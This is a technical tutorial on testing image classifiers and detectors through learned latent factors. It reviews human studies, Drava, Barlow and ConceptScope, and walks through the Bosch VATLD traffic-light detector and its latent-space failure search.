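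The study provides little evidence about individual factors. For clothes, the map showed two principal components that combine the VAE's 16 factors, and participants could move between images without knowing what any factor did. One map also came from the classifier's output and the other from the VAE's codes, so the slider alone may not explain the better score on the first task.

### Judging words and captions

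The three studies in Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, concern factors that already have names. A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and words into lists of numbers in the same space. The method CEDAR rotates this space so that about ten numbers hold most of the information about an image. It then names each number after the vocabulary word whose direction is closest to that number's axis.

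In the first study, 23 people compared two lists of five words for each of eight images, one from CEDAR and one from MSAE, a method that spreads the same information over many more numbers. They tended to prefer CEDAR's. In the second, 22 people saw three words from each method, mixed together, and selected all those that fitted the image. They usually chose two or three of CEDAR's words and at most one of MSAE's. In the third, 21 people rated captions for ten images. Captions from CEDAR's reduced description scored almost as high as those from the full description. Captions from a description reduced without the rotation rarely fitted the image.

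These results support CEDAR as a way to describe images, but they do not show that a factor controls the attribute in its name. CEDAR names each factor with the nearest word in its vocabulary, even when no word fits well. For example, Kubaty and colleagues show that the factor named "lure" responds to photographs of fishing, including anglers and freshly caught fish, so "fishing" would have been a better name. Nobody in the studies changed a factor and looked at the resulting image, and CEDAR could not have produced that image because it outputs words and captions. Each study also used only eight or ten images, so a few favourable examples could have influenced the result.

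The experiments with people thus provide evidence about quite different abilities:

| Study | What people did | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, sliders | Turned one image into another | Using factors | 75% solved with true attributes, 15% with an autoencoder (dSprites) |
| Ross and colleagues, names | Wrote names next to sliders | Naming factors | Similar names for many factors of the model with labels |
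| Vanbrabant and colleagues | Explained a classifier with the help of a map | Using the latent space as a whole | 90% against 63% on one of four tasks |
| Kubaty and colleagues, word lists | Chose the better of two lists | Preferring a description | CEDAR preferred to MSAE |
| Kubaty and colleagues, word selection | Selected words that fitted an image | Accepting names supplied by a model | More of CEDAR's words selected |
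| Kubaty and colleagues, captions | Rated three captions per image | Quality of a description | CEDAR close to the full description |

The slider and naming experiments are the most relevant for a tester who wants to generate darker street scenes. People's preferences are the weakest evidence, because people can prefer a list of words for a factor even when that factor changes three attributes at once.

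### An acceptance procedure

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, so you can reject a bad model before recruiting participants. None of the studies sets a pass mark for testing work, so the numbers here are starting points to adjust.

1. *Reconstruction.* Encode and redraw 200 photographs, and run the model under test on both versions. Vanbrabant and colleagues chose their VAE partly by how often the classifier's predictions survived this step. If the lamp colour disappears or the detector's output often changes, retrain with a weaker penalty or larger images. A GAN without an encoder skips this step, and the next one uses generated images whose codes are known.
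2. *Importances.* Remove inactive factors, label about 500 images that include the rare combinations, and compute the table of DCI importances. Keep factors that owe at least 80 per cent of their importance to one attribute. If no factor does so for an attribute that the test depends on, retrain with labels for it or with pairs of images that differ only in that attribute.
3. *Changes to the image.* Move each remaining factor up and down in 100 images and measure every listed attribute before and after. Brightness needs only a formula. For a classifier or vision-language model, first measure its accuracy on 100 generated images labelled by hand. Ask a person what else changed, too. A factor that alters a task-relevant attribute without being named for it fails, even if its importances looked good.
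4. *Names.* Let five people who did not train the model move the sliders and write down a name for each, without seeing one another's answers. Accept a name if four of them mean the same thing. If they disagree, the factor can stay as an unnamed control for the search, but it should not appear in a summary for other people.
5. *Use.* Give new participants instructions such as "make the scene darker and leave the lamp as it is", and compare their success with the same task on an ordinary autoencoder. If they do no better, return to step 3 and look for side effects of the factors they struggled with.

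If one factor is bad, the tester can set it aside instead of retraining. Retraining makes sense when the test needs an attribute that no accepted factor controls. The tester then has to repeat all five checks, because factor 3 may correspond to brightness in one training run and the shape of the housing in the next.

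## Summarising a dataset by its factors

Once some factors have passed the checks, the tester can summarise a dataset with one histogram per factor. Each histogram has example photographs for each bar and the model's error rate drawn over it. If errors cluster at one end of a factor, something else may still be causing them.

### From codes to histograms

1. *Encode.* Run the encoder on every training and test image and store the values of the accepted factors. With a VAE, store the mean μ instead of the noisy value z, so that a photograph always gets the same number.
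2. *Bin.* Divide the range of each factor into intervals and count the images in each.
3. *Show examples.* Display several real photographs from each bin beside the image that the decoder draws for that value. Include some that the decoder reconstructs badly, because their factor values are less trustworthy.
4. *Compare.* For each bin k, calculate its share pₖ of the training images and its share qₖ of the test images.
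5. *Overlay errors.* Run the model under test on the labelled test images. For each bin, calculate the *error rate*, which is the share of its images that the model gets wrong, and the *error coverage*, which is its share of all the errors.

The choice of bins affects how reliable the error rates are. Suppose a factor such as brightness follows a standard normal distribution over 10,000 images, and the tester divides it into 21 bins of equal width from −3 to 3, putting more extreme values in the end bins. The middle bin then holds about 1,140 images and each end bin 33. At an error rate of 6 per cent, an end bin has about two errors, and one more would raise its rate by 3 points. Bins with equal numbers of images would hold 476 each, which gives steadier rates but groups the darkest images with moderately dark ones.

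If the darkest bin holds 2 per cent of the training images and 10 per cent of the test images, then qₖ/pₖ = 5, and the model has trained on few images of a kind that is common in the test set. The same comparison works for the position of an object. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues) shows that caravans appear in quite different parts of the picture in the training and validation sets of CityScapes, a collection of street scenes. It also describes a traffic-light detector that had learned where lights usually appear. When researchers placed the same light at different points of a blank image, the detector gave it higher scores in places where the training set had many lights.

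Some of these histograms can be made without a learned encoder. Alsallakh and colleagues cropped 50,000 ImageNet photographs to the main object, shrank them to 40 × 40 pixels and computed principal components of the pixel values. The first component separated dark images from bright ones and explained about 24 per cent of the variance. The second separated dark objects on bright backgrounds from bright objects on dark backgrounds. A learned brightness factor should at least agree with such simple measurements.

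### An invented example: dark images and foliage

In an invented example, a traffic-light detector makes errors on 600 of 10,000 test images, or 6 per cent. The darkest 1,000 images contain 240 of the errors, so the error rate is 24 per cent for dark images and 4 per cent for the rest. Darkness seems to cause the higher error rate, and the obvious remedy is to collect night photographs.

The tester then splits the images by a second factor, which separates lights in front of foliage from lights in front of sky.

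| | Foliage | Sky | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 210 of 700 (30%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Bright | 270 of 900 (30%) | 90 of 8,100 (1.1%) | 360 of 9,000 (4%) |
| Both | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 120 of 8,400 (1.4%) | 600 of 10,000 (6%) |

The detector fails on 30 per cent of images with foliage behind the light, whether the images are dark or bright. Most of the 20-point gap in failure rate between dark and bright images exists because 70 per cent of the dark images have foliage behind the light, compared with 10 per cent of the bright ones.

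Darkness still raises the error rate in front of sky, from 1.1 to 10 per cent. With 300 dark sky images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher rate is about 7 to 14 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the dark images had the same mix of backgrounds as the bright ones, 10 per cent foliage and 90 per cent sky, their error rate would be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 per cent, and the overall gap would shrink from 20 points to 8.

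One can also compare the factors by error count. If the dark images had the error rates of bright images with the same background, they would contain 213 errors instead of 240, so darkness accounts for about 27. If the foliage images had the error rates of sky images with the same brightness, they would contain 80 errors instead of 480, so foliage accounts for about 400 and deserves attention first.

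This also affects predictions. Someone who expects half the images in use to be dark would predict an error rate of 14 per cent from the first comparison, but the rate would be 8 per cent if those dark images had the same backgrounds as the bright ones.

The table does not prove that foliage causes the errors. Roads lined with trees might also have smaller lamps, for example, and a split by lamp size could change the result again. To test whether foliage is the cause, the tester has to change only the background of an image, which a later section covers.

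### Correcting a factor that does not match the concept

The example depends on the assumption that the darkness factor measures darkness. People can use the browsing tool Drava to check such an assumption on real images and correct it. *DRAVA* (Wang, L'Yi and Gehlenborg, 2023) describes a factor that appeared to turn a person's head in a traversal. Sorting real photographs by this factor placed faces partly covered by a shadow or a flower among the turned heads, which the traversal had not revealed.

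Drava uses a β-VAE with rising capacity. It shows a histogram for each factor, with decoder images instead of numbers along the axis, and sorts the factors by how much they change the decoder's output, largest first. In a second window, the user arranges the real images by one or two factors and groups them into piles, with 21 piles per factor by default. A preview of each pile makes unusual images easier to spot. The user can merge piles, split them or drag an image to another pile.

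Drava can apply these corrections in two ways. A *local* update moves only images whose codes are close to those of the corrected images. A *global* update trains a small classifier, the *concept adaptor*, to predict the right pile from a hidden layer of the encoder. Drava first trains the adaptor on the existing piles, then trains it further with extra weight on the corrected images. The encoder and decoder do not change, so a tester who corrects "darkness" this way gets a better histogram, but moving the darkness slider in the generator still has the same side effects.

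Wang and colleagues tried Drava on four kinds of images:

- *Simple shapes.* A size factor put squares apart from hearts and ellipses, probably because a square covers more pixels at the same nominal scale. Regrouping the images gave a measure of scale that depended less on shape.
- *Faces.* In a sample of 1,000 celebrity photographs, few people had dark skin. The histogram made them look more common than they were, because the factor did not distinguish dark skin from shadow.
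- *Genome maps.* In 855 square regions of a map showing which parts of a chromosome touch, a factor for nested squares also responded to a thick diagonal line. Plotting the regions by this factor and by thickness separated the two, and the user could move the misplaced ones together.
- *Breast tissue.* In 1,745 image patches from one patient, dense and purple tissue often contained cancer. A classifier's confident misses were mostly purple but loose tissue, from places where cancer cells surrounded fat.

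The last case is close to what a tester wants, since it describes a group of serious errors in words that a pathologist can use. However, it comes from one patient, so the pattern may not hold for others. Wang and colleagues also suspected that dark skin was correlated with dark backgrounds in the face data. They dismissed this after finding faces with dark skin on light backgrounds and light skin on dark backgrounds, but such examples only rule out a perfect correlation. Counts like those in the foliage table would show whether a weaker one remained.

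Wang and colleagues evaluated the factors by sorting labelled images into classes using only thresholds on a single factor. They chose the thresholds that worked best on those same images, so the accuracies are slightly inflated.

| Concept | Guessing | One factor |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position of a shape | 33% | 87% |
| Vertical position of a shape | 33% | 93% |
| Scale of a shape | 33% | 62% |
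| Smiling | 50% | 70% |
| Bangs (a fringe) | 50% | 77% |

They then tested corrections on scale, smiling and bangs, the three weakest. A program supplied the correct group for 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the images in each of 15 rounds. The concept adaptor was generally more accurate than a classifier that had started with labels for 5 per cent of the images, though the gap narrowed as corrections accumulated. Correcting the images with the least certain predictions worked best. For 10,000 images, even 1 per cent per round adds up to 1,500 corrections. People would also make mistakes, which the program did not.

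Evidence from real users of Drava is limited. Five specialists watched a demonstration, tried the tool and commented favourably, but some found certain factors hard to interpret. One said he felt safer with local updates, although he agreed that large datasets need global ones. Wang and colleagues tested at most 32 factors, and their image browser handles about 2,000 images comfortably. They consider Drava unsuitable for ImageNet, because photographs of 1,000 kinds of object share too few attributes.

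### Features of a robust classifier

Researchers had already looked for failure groups in varied photographs without a generator. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) took their attributes from a second classifier, trained to give the right answer even after the most harmful small change to the pixels. They chose this kind of robust network because earlier work had found that people can interpret its features more easily. Each number in the layer before the robust classifier's output serves as a feature. These features describe the images, but the model under test can be an ordinary classifier and need not use them.

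Their method, Barlow, works on one class at a time. It takes either all images with that label, to study what the model misses, or all images with that prediction, to study false alarms. It then

1. selects the 20 features that carry most mutual information about whether the model was wrong;
2. fits a decision tree, with at most three levels, that separates errors from correct answers by thresholds on these features;
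3. reports the groups at the ends of the branches that have both a high error rate and a high error coverage.

Barlow shows what a feature means by displaying the six images with the highest values for it, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to increase the feature.

On ImageNet photographs of purses, a standard classifier had an error rate of 31 per cent. The rate was 42 per cent for images with a low value of a feature that seemed to detect buckles, and this group contained 64 per cent of the errors, so the rate for the remaining purses was about 21 per cent. When the classifier predicted a Rhodesian Ridgeback, a breed of dog, it was wrong 21 per cent of the time overall and 32 per cent of the time when a feature for dog collars was low. A person has to decide which features are spurious, because buckles are part of many purses but collars are unrelated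 to a dog's breed.

Singla and colleagues rank groups by the product of error rate and error coverage. In the invented example, the dark group scores 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.096 and the foliage group 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, so Barlow would rank foliage higher. They also evaluated groups against two minimums, an error rate at least 10 points above average and coverage above 20 per cent. Dark sky, with an error rate of 10 per cent and coverage of 5 per cent, fails both. These limits keep the report short, but they would leave out dark sky, the one place where darkness has an effect.

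In an online study, 312 workers described 1,200 feature visualisations. For more than 800 of the features, their average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3 on a five-point scale. Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft then examined two groups of images each. All could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could do so for both. One recognised a hair detector in the features for seat belts. The practitioners most often proposed collecting more data, but this is sensible only if the feature is connected with the cause, and Singla and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

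### Sparse autoencoders

More recent work gets its attributes from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on varied images for general use, such as CLIP. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, rewrites that network's features as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Let z be the features of one small patch of an image. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(Aᵀz), ẑ = Bᵀf,

where A and B are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one *concept*, and the matching row of B is what that concept adds to the features. Training minimises

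‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the copy of the features, and the second penalises every active concept. If a patch contains a single concept with true strength s, whose row of B has length 1, the best value of f is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 0.6 becomes 0.5 and a strength of 0.08 becomes 0, so weak concepts switch off. Some SAEs achieve this by keeping only the k largest values and setting the others to zero.

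A VAE compresses an image into perhaps ten numbers and redraws the image from them. An SAE expands an image's features into thousands of numbers, nearly all zero, which lets it describe photographs of very different things. But it reconstructs only the features, so it can't generate a darker version of a street photograph.

The histograms also look different. A brightness factor places every photograph on one scale. An SAE may instead have separate concepts for night streets, dim rooms and shadows, with no scale that connects them. Each concept is zero for most images, so its histogram has a tall bar at zero and a short tail. The most useful summary is the share of images in which the concept is active and its average strength in those images. An average over the whole dataset can mislead, because 0.05 could come from 5 per cent of the images at a strength of 1 or from half of them at a strength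 of 0.1.

*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses these counts to find common and rare concepts when selecting training images. *LatentDiff* (2026) finds the images that most distinguish two datasets by combining an SAE with an estimate of the datasets' density ratio, the continuous counterpart of qₖ/pₖ.

### Target, context and bias concepts

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE to find unwanted patterns in labelled image collections. In ImageNet, about 75 per cent of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15 per cent are under water, so a classifier could learn to rely on sand to identify them.

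Choi and Lim trained the SAE on CLIP features of 1.28 million ImageNet images. CLIP divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and gives each patch 1,024 features, from which the SAE computes 32,768 concept strengths. They discarded concepts that never exceeded a strength of 0.5 and those that were active in too many images, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named each of these from its five strongest images, for about $7 in total. The names are for human readers and do not affect the later steps.

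ConceptScope then sorts the concepts of each class into three types. *Target* concepts are needed to recognise the class, like a turtle's shell. *Context* concepts appear alongside the class, like water or sand. *Bias* concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class.

To separate target from context, ConceptScope hides the patches where a concept is active, or hides everything else. It measures how well each version matches the class name by P, the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the picture and for the name. Averaged over 128 images of the class,

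necessity = P(whole image) / P(image without the concept),

sufficiency = P(concept alone) / P(whole image).

The *alignment score* is the mean of necessity and sufficiency. For a freight car, hiding the train lowered P from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only the train raised it to 0.27. The train's necessity is therefore 1.25, its sufficiency 1.08 and its alignment score 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks hardly changed P, and the tracks alone gave a lower value than the whole picture. The train is classed as a target concept and the tracks as context. Choi and Lim set the threshold between the two at the average score for the class plus a multiple of the standard deviation, choosing the multiple that gave the clearest separation. They compute scores only for the 20 strongest concepts in each class.

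A context concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. This rule compares concepts within one class and does not check whether a concept is more common there than in other classes, so sky could count as a bias for every outdoor class. A bias concept is therefore a candidate for a tester to investigate, even if the model under test ignores it.

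CLIP has its own biases, which could affect the alignment score. Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds, and CLIP matched the word "albatross" better with the ocean images (0.281) than with the forest ones (0.252). But the ocean concept's alignment score was at most 0.88, while the seabird concept's was at least 1.05, so ocean still counted as context. Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also gave similar classifications (Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement).

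### How well ConceptScope finds known attributes and biases

Choi and Lim first checked whether single concepts match human-annotated attributes. For each attribute in six datasets, they used training labels to choose the best concept, then predicted the attribute in new images from that concept's strength. They measured the F₁ score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. ConceptScope averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for captions from the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT and 0.43 for captions from BLIP-2. The comparison somewhat favours ConceptScope, since the caption methods did not use labels to tune a threshold. ConceptScope scored 0.78 for backgrounds in bird photographs, but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions.

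Concept strength also correlated with CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, at 0.71 on average. Choi and Lim calculated this after averaging within 100 groups of images, which removes much of the variation between individual images, so the correlation doesn't show that concept strength is accurate for a single photograph.

ConceptScope tests its bias detection on three datasets with known patterns. In Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training set are in front of water. In CelebA, about 93 per cent of the blond people are women. In NICO++, each of six classes has its own usual background in 75, 90 or 95 per cent of its training images. ConceptScope found bias concepts in the training data and, for each one, selected the ten test images in which it was strongest. The score is the share of those images that contained the biased attribute.

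| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NICO++, usual background in 75% | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, usual background in 90% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, usual background in 95% | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

The other methods train a classifier and look for groups among its errors, whereas ConceptScope needs only the data. It clearly outperforms them on NICO++, and its results differed little across four separately trained SAEs. But the score covers only the ten strongest images, so it does not measure how many affected images ConceptScope would find. The planted patterns are also strong, and a bias that affects 20 per cent of a class might be much harder to detect.

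In datasets without bias labels, ConceptScope linked mannequins with necklaces, bridegrooms with East Asian settings and ice rinks with New York. It found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. The example images make these patterns plausible, but without bias labels nobody can calculate how many are correct.

Choi and Lim also divided the test images of each class, much as in the foliage table, by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than in the average training image. For 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and lowest when both were weak. This suggests that the concepts are related to difficulty, although images with weak concepts may be hard for other reasons, such as a small or unclear object.

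Connecting a concept with a particular model requires using that model. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks at how concept strengths change when a small gradient step corrects an error. A bias concept tends to strengthen when the step corrects a missed case and weaken when it corrects a false alarm. Concepts that genuinely belong to the class show much less of this asymmetry.

### What a summary can miss

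The tester can't find an attribute that the encoder has dropped. If a VAE draws every lamp muddy yellow, errors on red lamps will be scattered over the histograms of all the other factors. ConceptScope has a similar difficulty with small objects, because it averages concept strengths over 257 positions (256 patches and the whole image). A traffic light with a strength of 1 in a single patch adds only 0.004 to the average. Cropping around the light or using the strongest patch instead of the average would help. Looking through a random sample of errors, especially those in bins with low error rates, can also reveal attributes that are missing from the list.

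Binning can hide rare cases even if the encoder has recorded them. Suppose a bin of 500 images includes 20 foggy images with 18 errors, while the other 480 have only 7. The bin's overall error rate is 5 per cent, so if the dataset's average is 6 per cent, a tester would have little reason to inspect it. Splitting by every factor at once is not practical, because ten factors with five bins each give 9.8 million combinations. Splitting by two factors at a time gives 25 cells for each of the 45 pairs, or 1,125 in total, with an average of 400 images per cell in a dataset of 10,000. The tester can start with the pairs that matter for the task and check the number of images in every cell.

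Scanning many factors also produces patterns by chance. Twenty factors with 21 bins each give 420 error rates. If errors were unrelated to every factor, about 21 of these rates would still differ significantly from the average at the usual 5 per cent level. With 3,103 concepts, about 155 would. Barlow is open to the same problem because it selects features, fits the tree and measures the error rates on the same images.

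A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms. In a bin of 476 images with an expected error rate of 6 per cent, 39 errors would be significant if this were the only test. Dividing the 5 per cent level by 420 tests (a Bonferroni correction) raises the threshold to about 49 errors. A simpler approach is to look for patterns in one half of the images and measure their error rates in the other. Photographs from the same drive should stay in the same half, since near-copies in the other half would repeat a chance pattern. In the invented example, it took a second factor to expose the mistake about darkness. Neither precaution would have done so, because 240 errors instead of an expected 60 could hardly be chance.

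## A traffic-light detector tested from end to end

VATLD, a tool built at the German engineering company Bosch, used one set of learned factors to summarise a dataset, search for failures and repair a detector. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool and a trial of it on public photographs. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the IEEE VIS conference in October 2020. The tool's networks are small by today's standards, so the figures below are for one detector of that time. The procedure is less dated, and most of the mistakes one can make with it are still easy to make.

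### The photographs

Bosch published the dataset, Bosch Small Traffic Lights, for prototyping detectors and warns against using it for production. It has 5,093 training photographs with 10,756 labelled lights, and 8,334 test photographs with 13,486 labelled lights. Each photograph measures 1,280 × 720 pixels, and the median light is about 8.5 pixels wide. The two sets come from separate drives in the same region. The training photographs are frames taken about two seconds apart, while the test photographs are all the frames of a continuous recording at about 15 frames per second. The whole test set therefore covers about nine minutes of driving, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same lights.

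Dataset Ninja, a website with statistics on public image collections, lists the labels by colour. The table combines round lights and arrows.

| | Green | Red | Yellow | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training lights | 5,422 | 4,164 | 444 | 726 |
| Test lights | 7,569 | 5,321 | 154 | 449 |

At this frame rate, 154 yellow labels amount to about ten seconds of a single yellow light in view, or less if several lamps at a junction were yellow at once. Any score for yellow lights therefore depends on a few real events. Many of the "off" labels belong to working lights that flicker faster than the camera records, so they look dark in some frames.

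### The detector and its score

The detector is an SSD (single-shot multibox detector) with a small network called MobileNet V1 as its first stage. It processes the photograph once, at several scales, and proposes boxes of different shapes at every position. Each box gets a confidence score for red, green, yellow, off and background. Where several boxes overlap heavily, the detector keeps the one with the highest score.

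A predicted box counts as correct if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the labelled box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A light in the test set is about 9 × 27 pixels on average. If the detector places a box of that size 3 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 6 × 27 = 162 pixels and together cover 324, so the IoU is 0.5. The usual threshold is 0.5, which is quite strict for such small objects.

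*Average precision*, or AP, combines missed lights and false alarms in one number. Precision is the share of the predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real lights that the detector finds. Suppose a photograph has three lights and the detector predicts four boxes that are, from most to least confident, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. After the third, both are 2/3. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The detector never finds the third light, which therefore adds nothing to the area, so AP is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56.

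The Bosch detector had an AP of 0.478 at an IoU of 0.5. This is an unweighted average over four classes: green (0.752), yellow (0.560), red (0.599) and "off", which Gou and colleagues leave blank. The average is 0.478 only if "off" counts as 0, so a detector that was perfect on the three colours would have scored 0.75. The version that Bosch lists with the dataset had an AP of 0.41, also with 0.00 for "off".

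This average gives the 154 yellow lights as much weight as the 7,569 green ones, which matters when comparing the repairs.

### An autoencoder with four terms in its loss

Gou and colleagues cropped 10,683 lights from the training photographs, resized each crop to 64 × 64 pixels and trained a β-VAE with 32 factors on them. The loss is

MSE(o, õ) + γ |KL − C| + μ CE(y, ỹ) + ν Σ ‖φₗ(o) − φₗ(õ)‖²,

where o is the crop and õ the decoder's copy of it. The first two terms are the pixel error and the capacity penalty from Burgess and colleagues, with γ = 100 and C rising to 20. The other two rely on a separate classifier that had already learned to name the colour of a traffic light. One is the *prediction loss* (μ = 4), a cross-entropy that penalises the autoencoder when the classifier cannot read the right colour y from the copy. The other is the *perceptual loss* (ν = 1), which compares the classifier's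 feature maps φₗ, layer by layer, for the crop and the copy.

These terms should keep the decoder from drawing every lamp muddy yellow, but they also weaken a claim in the paper. When the experts saw that the main direction of variation in the codes ran from green to red, Gou and colleagues remarked that the model had learned this from the data and that they had not explicitly used colour attributes. The loss does not specify which factor should hold the colour, but one term uses the colour labels directly and another uses the features of a network trained on them. The result is therefore no evidence that the method would find an unlabelled attribute. Brightness is a better example because it had no labels.

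The code can hold at most ln 10,683 ≈ 9.3 nats of information about which of the 10,683 training images it came from. If the KL term, summed over the factors, reaches its target capacity of 20 nats, the other 10.7 must come from dependence between factors or from factor values that depart from the prior. The penalty therefore puts less pressure on the factors to be independent than its name suggests. Gou and colleagues do not report a disentanglement score, and the experts' findings with the tool suggest that at least one factor mixed several attributes.

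### The tile map

The interface has four linked views. A summary shows how many lights the detector missed and how many boxes were false alarms, along with histograms of size, IoU, confidence and robustness. The user can select a range in one histogram to filter everything else.

The largest view, *TileScape*, is a map on which lights with similar codes lie close together. By default, its axes are the first two principal components of all 32 factors, but they can also be any two factors. The program divides the map into square tiles and shows the light with the median score in each. It can also colour the tiles by confidence, so that weak regions stand out among tens of thousands of lights. The median can hide failures. If the detector misses 40 of the 100 lights in a tile, the tile still looks fine because the median light is among the other 60.

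A third view has one row of bars for each factor, with small pictures of the lights in each bar and a grey outline of the training data behind them. It shows the previous section's comparison of training and test shares for all factors together. The fourth view shows the detector running on the full street photograph, where the user can swap the light for an altered version and see how the score changes.

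VATLD helps the user decide which of the 32 unnamed factors to inspect first. The user draws a loop around some suspicious tiles, and the program ranks the factors by mutual information, which measures how well each one separates the selected lights from the rest. Suppose the selection holds 1,000 of 10,000 lights. If factor A is high for 80 per cent of the selected lights and 10 per cent of the others, knowing whether it is high gives 0.16 bits of information about whether a light belongs to the selection. If factor B is high for 50 per cent of the selected lights and 30 per cent of the others, it gives 0.01 bits, so A ranks above B.

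A factor can rank high without causing the failures, as darkness would have in the invented foliage example. The ranking also scores each factor separately, so it can miss combinations, such as lights that are both yellow and small.

### What the experts found

Four specialists in testing driving functions worked with Gou and colleagues for over a year. They started from the map of the test lights. Their findings fall into a few groups.

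The detector was less confident on red lights than on green ones. One weak region at the red end of the map was puzzling because its lights looked clear and bright. Factors 7 and 13 came top of the ranking. Images at the low end of both showed very bright red lights, which were much more common in the test set than in the training set. Red lights make up 39 per cent of both sets, so a tester who compared only the colour labels would have missed this difference.

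Factor 28 separated a cluster of low-confidence yellow lights. Gou and colleagues call yellow under-represented in the training data, where its share is 4 per cent, but its share of the test set is only 1 per cent. The two sets therefore do not differ in the way they do for bright red lights. The detector may have had too few yellow examples to train on.

*Dark lights.* In the middle of the map, the detector did badly on dark lights of unclear colour, even though the training set had plenty of them. The search described below also found failures most easily on these lights. The experts went back to the street photographs and found that the lights were far away, in the shadow of a building or tree, or partly hidden. Collecting more photographs of the same kind may not help much, because some of these lights have little colour to detect.

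The experts selected confident detections that matched no labelled light and found real traffic lights that the annotators had missed. Less confident unmatched detections included pedestrian signals and the rear lights of cars. This required only the summary view's filters, not the learned factors. It is also the easiest finding to verify, since it only takes a look at the photograph.

Factor 7 appears in the first three groups. Its low end corresponds to bright red and its middle to unclear colour, while a range just below zero helps to pick out yellow. The factor could be a colour scale across these values, but then brightness changes along with colour. By the checks proposed earlier, a tester could use factor 7 to find images but should not call it "colour" in a report.

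### The search, line by line

For the search, Gou and colleagues treat the detector as having only two classes, traffic light and background. A light's score f is the highest confidence among the predicted boxes that overlap its labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5, or zero if there are none. A score below 0.5 counts as a failure. The test therefore finds missed lights but not colour errors, such as a red light classified as green.

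The search needs no access to the inside of the detector. For each light in a training photograph, it runs as follows.

1. Run the detector on the original photograph. If f is already below 0.5, stop.
2. Encode the cropped light as z, a list of 32 numbers.
3. Draw 512 lists σₖ of 32 standard normal numbers and make 512 disturbed codes, zₖ = z + 0.5σₖ.
4. Decode each one, paste the resulting light into the photograph in place of the original, and record the detector's score fₖ.
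5. Subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. Call the results f̂ₖ.
6. Estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest: g = (1 / (512 × 0.5)) Σ σₖ f̂ₖ.
7. Move the code a small step the other way, z ← z − 0.01g. If a factor is now more than two standard deviations from where it started, set it back to that limit.
8. Decode the new code, paste the light into the photograph and run the detector. If the score is below 0.5, save the image and the total shift ε. Otherwise return to step 7, at most 500 times.
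9. If the detector still finds the light, record the full two standard deviations as the shift for every factor.

Step 6 works because the average of σₖf̂ₖ for one factor is roughly the correlation between that factor and the score. Suppose the darkness factor has a correlation of −0.5 with the score. Its gradient is then −0.5/0.5 = −1, and each step darkens the light by 0.01. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1, it reaches the limit after 200 steps.

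The program estimates the gradient only once per light, so the code moves in a straight line until some factor reaches its limit. A new estimate at every step would follow the detector's behaviour more closely, but it would take up to 256,000 detector runs per light instead of about 1,000. A detector of this type takes 38 milliseconds to process one image, according to Bosch's page. At that speed, even with one estimate per light, the program would take between 39 and 78 hours to process the 7,286 lights that Gou and colleagues attacked, without parallel processing.

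The search made the detector fail on 6,830 of those 7,286 lights, or 93.7 per cent. (The paper gives this number as 6,803 in the repair experiments.) The detector had already missed nearly a third of the 10,683 training lights, so the search wasn't needed to show that it failed. The generated images are useful because they show what turns a detected light into a missed one.

The 93.7 per cent is hard to interpret because the algorithm checks that the detector finds the original light, but not that it still finds the decoder's copy before any factor is changed. If blur or a visible edge around the pasted patch is enough to hide the light, the search succeeds at the first step and wrongly attributes the miss to a tiny shift in the factors. Anyone repeating the test could rule this out by pasting the unchanged copy first and excluding the lights that the detector misses.

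### All 32 factors at once

Gou and colleagues call the search results interpretable because the factors that change have a visible meaning, but the algorithm doesn't limit how many factors change at once. A saved image can be darker, less red and slightly rotated, with a different background, and the tester cannot tell which of these changes made the detector fail.

Some of the movement is noise. For a factor with no effect on the score, the correlation estimated from 512 copies is typically off by 1/√512 = 0.044, which gives a gradient of 0.09. After 100 steps the factor has drifted by about 0.09. That is small for one factor, but 31 factors can drift at the same time.

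The arrows in the interface partly make up for this by showing which way the search pushes the lights in each bar, so a pattern across many lights can stand out from the noise. For factor 7 in the weak region, the arrows pointed towards the middle, where the colour is unclear. This makes sense, but a light pushed far enough towards no colour is no longer a valid test image.

### The robustness score

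To compare lights, Gou and colleagues turn the shift into a score between 0 and 1:

sr = (1 / (λD)) Σ |εⱼ| / std(zⱼ).

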